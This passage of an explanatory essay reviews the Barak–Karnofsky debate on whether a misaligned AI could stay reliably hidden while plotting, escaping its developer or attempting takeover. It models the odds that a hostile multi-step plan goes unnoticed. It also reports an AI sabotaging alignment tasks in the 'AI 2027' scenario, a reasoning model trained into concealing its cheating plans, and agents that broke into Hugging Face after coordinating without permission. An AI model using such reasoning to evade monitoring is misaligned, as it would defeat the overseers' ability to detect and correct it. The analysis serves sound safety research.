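repeated runs: *δ* ≈ *e*^(−*ck*)  larger networks: *δ* ≈ *k*^(−*α*), with *α* below 1

Here *δ* is the error rate, *k* is the factor by which the developer increases computation, and *c* and *α* are constants. With repeated runs, each tenfold cut in errors takes the same number of extra runs. With larger networks, if *α* is ½, each tenfold cut takes 100 times as much computation, so going from 10% errors to 0.01% takes a million times as much. Barak therefore expected AI to do things 10 or 100 times more impressive than what it could do in 2023 before it became 99.9% reliable at those earlier tasks.

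Karnofsky answered with the scaffolding argument. People are quite unreliable too, he wrote, and they become highly reliable, when they do, by putting in more effort where it matters, consulting one another and using systems and procedures. AI systems with low baseline reliability could do the same. He thought this applied equally to deception, because people who consider it very important to deceive someone will also use these methods.

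Barak accepted that extra effort could make AI more reliable, but he knew of no way to get exponential improvement with little effort. To have a 99.9% chance of escaping detection, an AI system would therefore have to put in a lot of extra effort. People might notice this effort, or notice that the system was doing its assigned work less well.

Karnofsky doubted that the burden would be so great. People go undercover, stage coups and work for years with colleagues they would like to fire. They don't have to be perfect, because much behaviour is ambiguous, and developers might likewise dismiss an AI system's odd incidents as bugs. Ordinary work also requires people to watch for rare situations that call for a different response, so such vigilance need not look unusual.

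"AI 2027" contains elements of both positions. In the scenario, researchers find that adding random noise to OpenBrain's newest model makes it better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. This is the kind of visible loss of performance that Barak expected. But the evidence is inconclusive and the company's leaders disagree about what to do, which fits Karnofsky's point about ambiguity. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how a real company would fare.

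### What reasoning models have changed

Barak's claims about scaling describe the models of 2023. He observed that ChatGPT spent the same effort on a joke as on medical advice, and correctly predicted that this would change. Developers have since built reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and can take longer on harder ones.

This extra thinking improves accuracy, but it takes a lot of computation. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's results on a mathematics competition. Each doubling of thinking time added roughly the same number of percentage points. This looks more like Barak's resource-intensive kind of improvement than his less demanding kind, although the chart stopped well short of the 99.9% range he was discussing.

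Agents have achieved high reliability at little extra cost on at least one task, the million-step puzzle, where voting removed errors. But each step of the puzzle had one right answer and people had supplied the strategy, and neither condition holds for a long deception. On more varied work, Rabanser and colleagues found that the overall reliability of agents improved only a little over two years of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The Asterisk essay likewise predicts that reasoning models will reduce simple confusions without eliminating them.

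Two of Barak's examples are dated. An agent can now use a calculator to multiply, and driverless taxis, his example of a product held back by unreliability, now carry passengers in several American cities. The taxis support Karnofsky's side of the argument because their record depends partly on the scaffolding around the driving software.

Reasoning models also provide some evidence that the extra effort of deception can be visible, though a developer can accidentally train a model to conceal it. Anyone who read the reasoning of OpenAI's cheating model, described earlier, could see what it planned, until penalties trained it to leave its plans out.

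### How a hostile plan differs from open work

Karnofsky's comparison assumes that scaffolding works as well for deception as for honest work. In a hospital, anyone who notices a mistake has a reason to help correct it, whereas someone who notices a mistake in a hostile plan has a reason to stop the plan. Having more people watching therefore makes a hospital more reliable but a hostile plan less reliable, unless all of those people are part of the plot.

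Work done openly also allows many more attempts. The agents that translated Bun could run its tests repeatedly, and a failure usually meant only more repairs. But agents carrying out a hostile plan can't rehearse the decisive steps under real conditions, and a single mistake may end the plan.

How much this matters depends on whether people recognise the mistakes for what they are. Suppose that a plan has *n* steps, the agents slip on a share *q* of them, and people recognise a share *s* of the slips as signs of hostility. If the slips are independent,

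P(nobody recognises the plan) = (1 − *q* × *s*)ⁿ

If the plan takes 1,000 steps and each step has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a slip, the plan stays hidden 37% of the time if people recognise every slip, 61% if they recognise half and 90% if they recognise a tenth. Karnofsky is therefore right that the agents would not need to be perfect. But the formula overstates their chances because it treats each slip separately, and an investigator who has already seen three odd incidents will look harder at the fourth.

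Scaffolding is also hard to hide, because reviewers have to see the work and agents that divide up a job have to exchange instructions and results. The agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated without permission, but investigators could read their messages afterwards. Human plotters also risk a member informing on them. That risk grows with each recruit, just as the risk of a traitor grows with each guard in Sagan's example. Copies of one model might be less likely to betray one another if they shared an aim. But they would also share blind spots, so if one copy overlooked a flaw, the others could easily miss it too.

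Coups, one of Karnofsky's examples, suggest how reliable human plotters are. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. The count leaves out plots that governments discovered before anyone acted, so the success rate for all plots was lower. Many plotters were army officers with staffs, procedures and disciplined subordinates, but they were still far less reliable than airlines.

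This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a takeover attempt with a 50% chance of success would be a terrible risk. An AI system may need to meet Barak's standard of 99.9% to stay hidden for years, but it might act on much worse odds. Barak would presumably reply that less successful attempts will come first. He argued that, unless progress is extremely fast, disasters should serve as warnings before any irrecoverable catastrophe. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, arguably led to arms control that has so far helped to prevent a nuclear war.

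If each takeover attempt had a 10% chance of success and nobody learned from the failures, an average of nine failures would come before the first success. Learning from them should lower the odds that later attempts succeed. But there would still be a one in ten chance that the first attempt succeeded without warning.

### What defenders can do

Defenders can use scaffolding too. Barak, who writes on the forum LessWrong as boazbarak, argues in other comments there that the right comparison is between whole systems, not between one person and one AI, since people defending a computer network will also have AI tools. He expects attackers and defenders to keep competing to find security flaws, as they do now, without AI necessarily giving either side an advantage.

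In the *Playbook*, Karnofsky similarly hopes that careful developers will join forces until they outnumber the careless ones and can slow or stop them. He compares aligned AI systems to law-abiding people, who face many constraints that criminals ignore but are still more powerful collectively. Greater numbers would help less if some attacks were far easier to carry out than to prevent, a possibility he considers plausible but doesn't assume.

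Barak and Karnofsky also discussed whether an AI system could escape from its developer and survive in hiding. Barak pointed out that a very large model needs a lot of computing equipment, which people might be able to track, so an escaped AI system could be easier to find than an escaped prisoner. Karnofsky thought this was a good point but saw no sign that anyone was preparing to do the tracking. The *Playbook* notes that a person who stole a model might also have to rebuild much of the software and many of the procedures around it to get its full benefit.

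Making ordinary agents more reliable would help defenders, because accidental faults make hostile acts harder to spot. Suppose a company sees 1,000 odd incidents a month, one of them hostile. If more reliable agents caused 90% fewer accidental faults, about one incident in 100 would be hostile, and staff could spend about ten times as long investigating each.

Reliable agents may tempt a company to dismiss the staff who review their work. Firms pay for review largely because agents make mistakes, and a firm whose agents err once in 10,000 tasks may see little reason to keep paying. Karnofsky worried that the commercial incentives for reducing risk would fade before the need did. A good record on accidental errors is also weak evidence about deliberate ones. A reviewer who catches 70% of accidental errors may catch far fewer of the errors an agent chooses because she is likely to miss them.

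The two camps in the Asterisk essay largely agree on current policy. They want developers to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, build controls that would work even if it is, and keep AI from running critical systems by itself. They disagree about whether these measures will be enough later. Kokotajlo's group expects such controls to fail as AI systems become increasingly superhuman, and so considers it essential to solve alignment first.

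The essay also suggests that using AI more widely could help defenders prepare for attacks. But the obstacles that slow adoption of agents in ordinary work may also slow their use in defence. For example, a power company that takes ten years to trust agents with its billing is unlikely to use them to defend its network much sooner.
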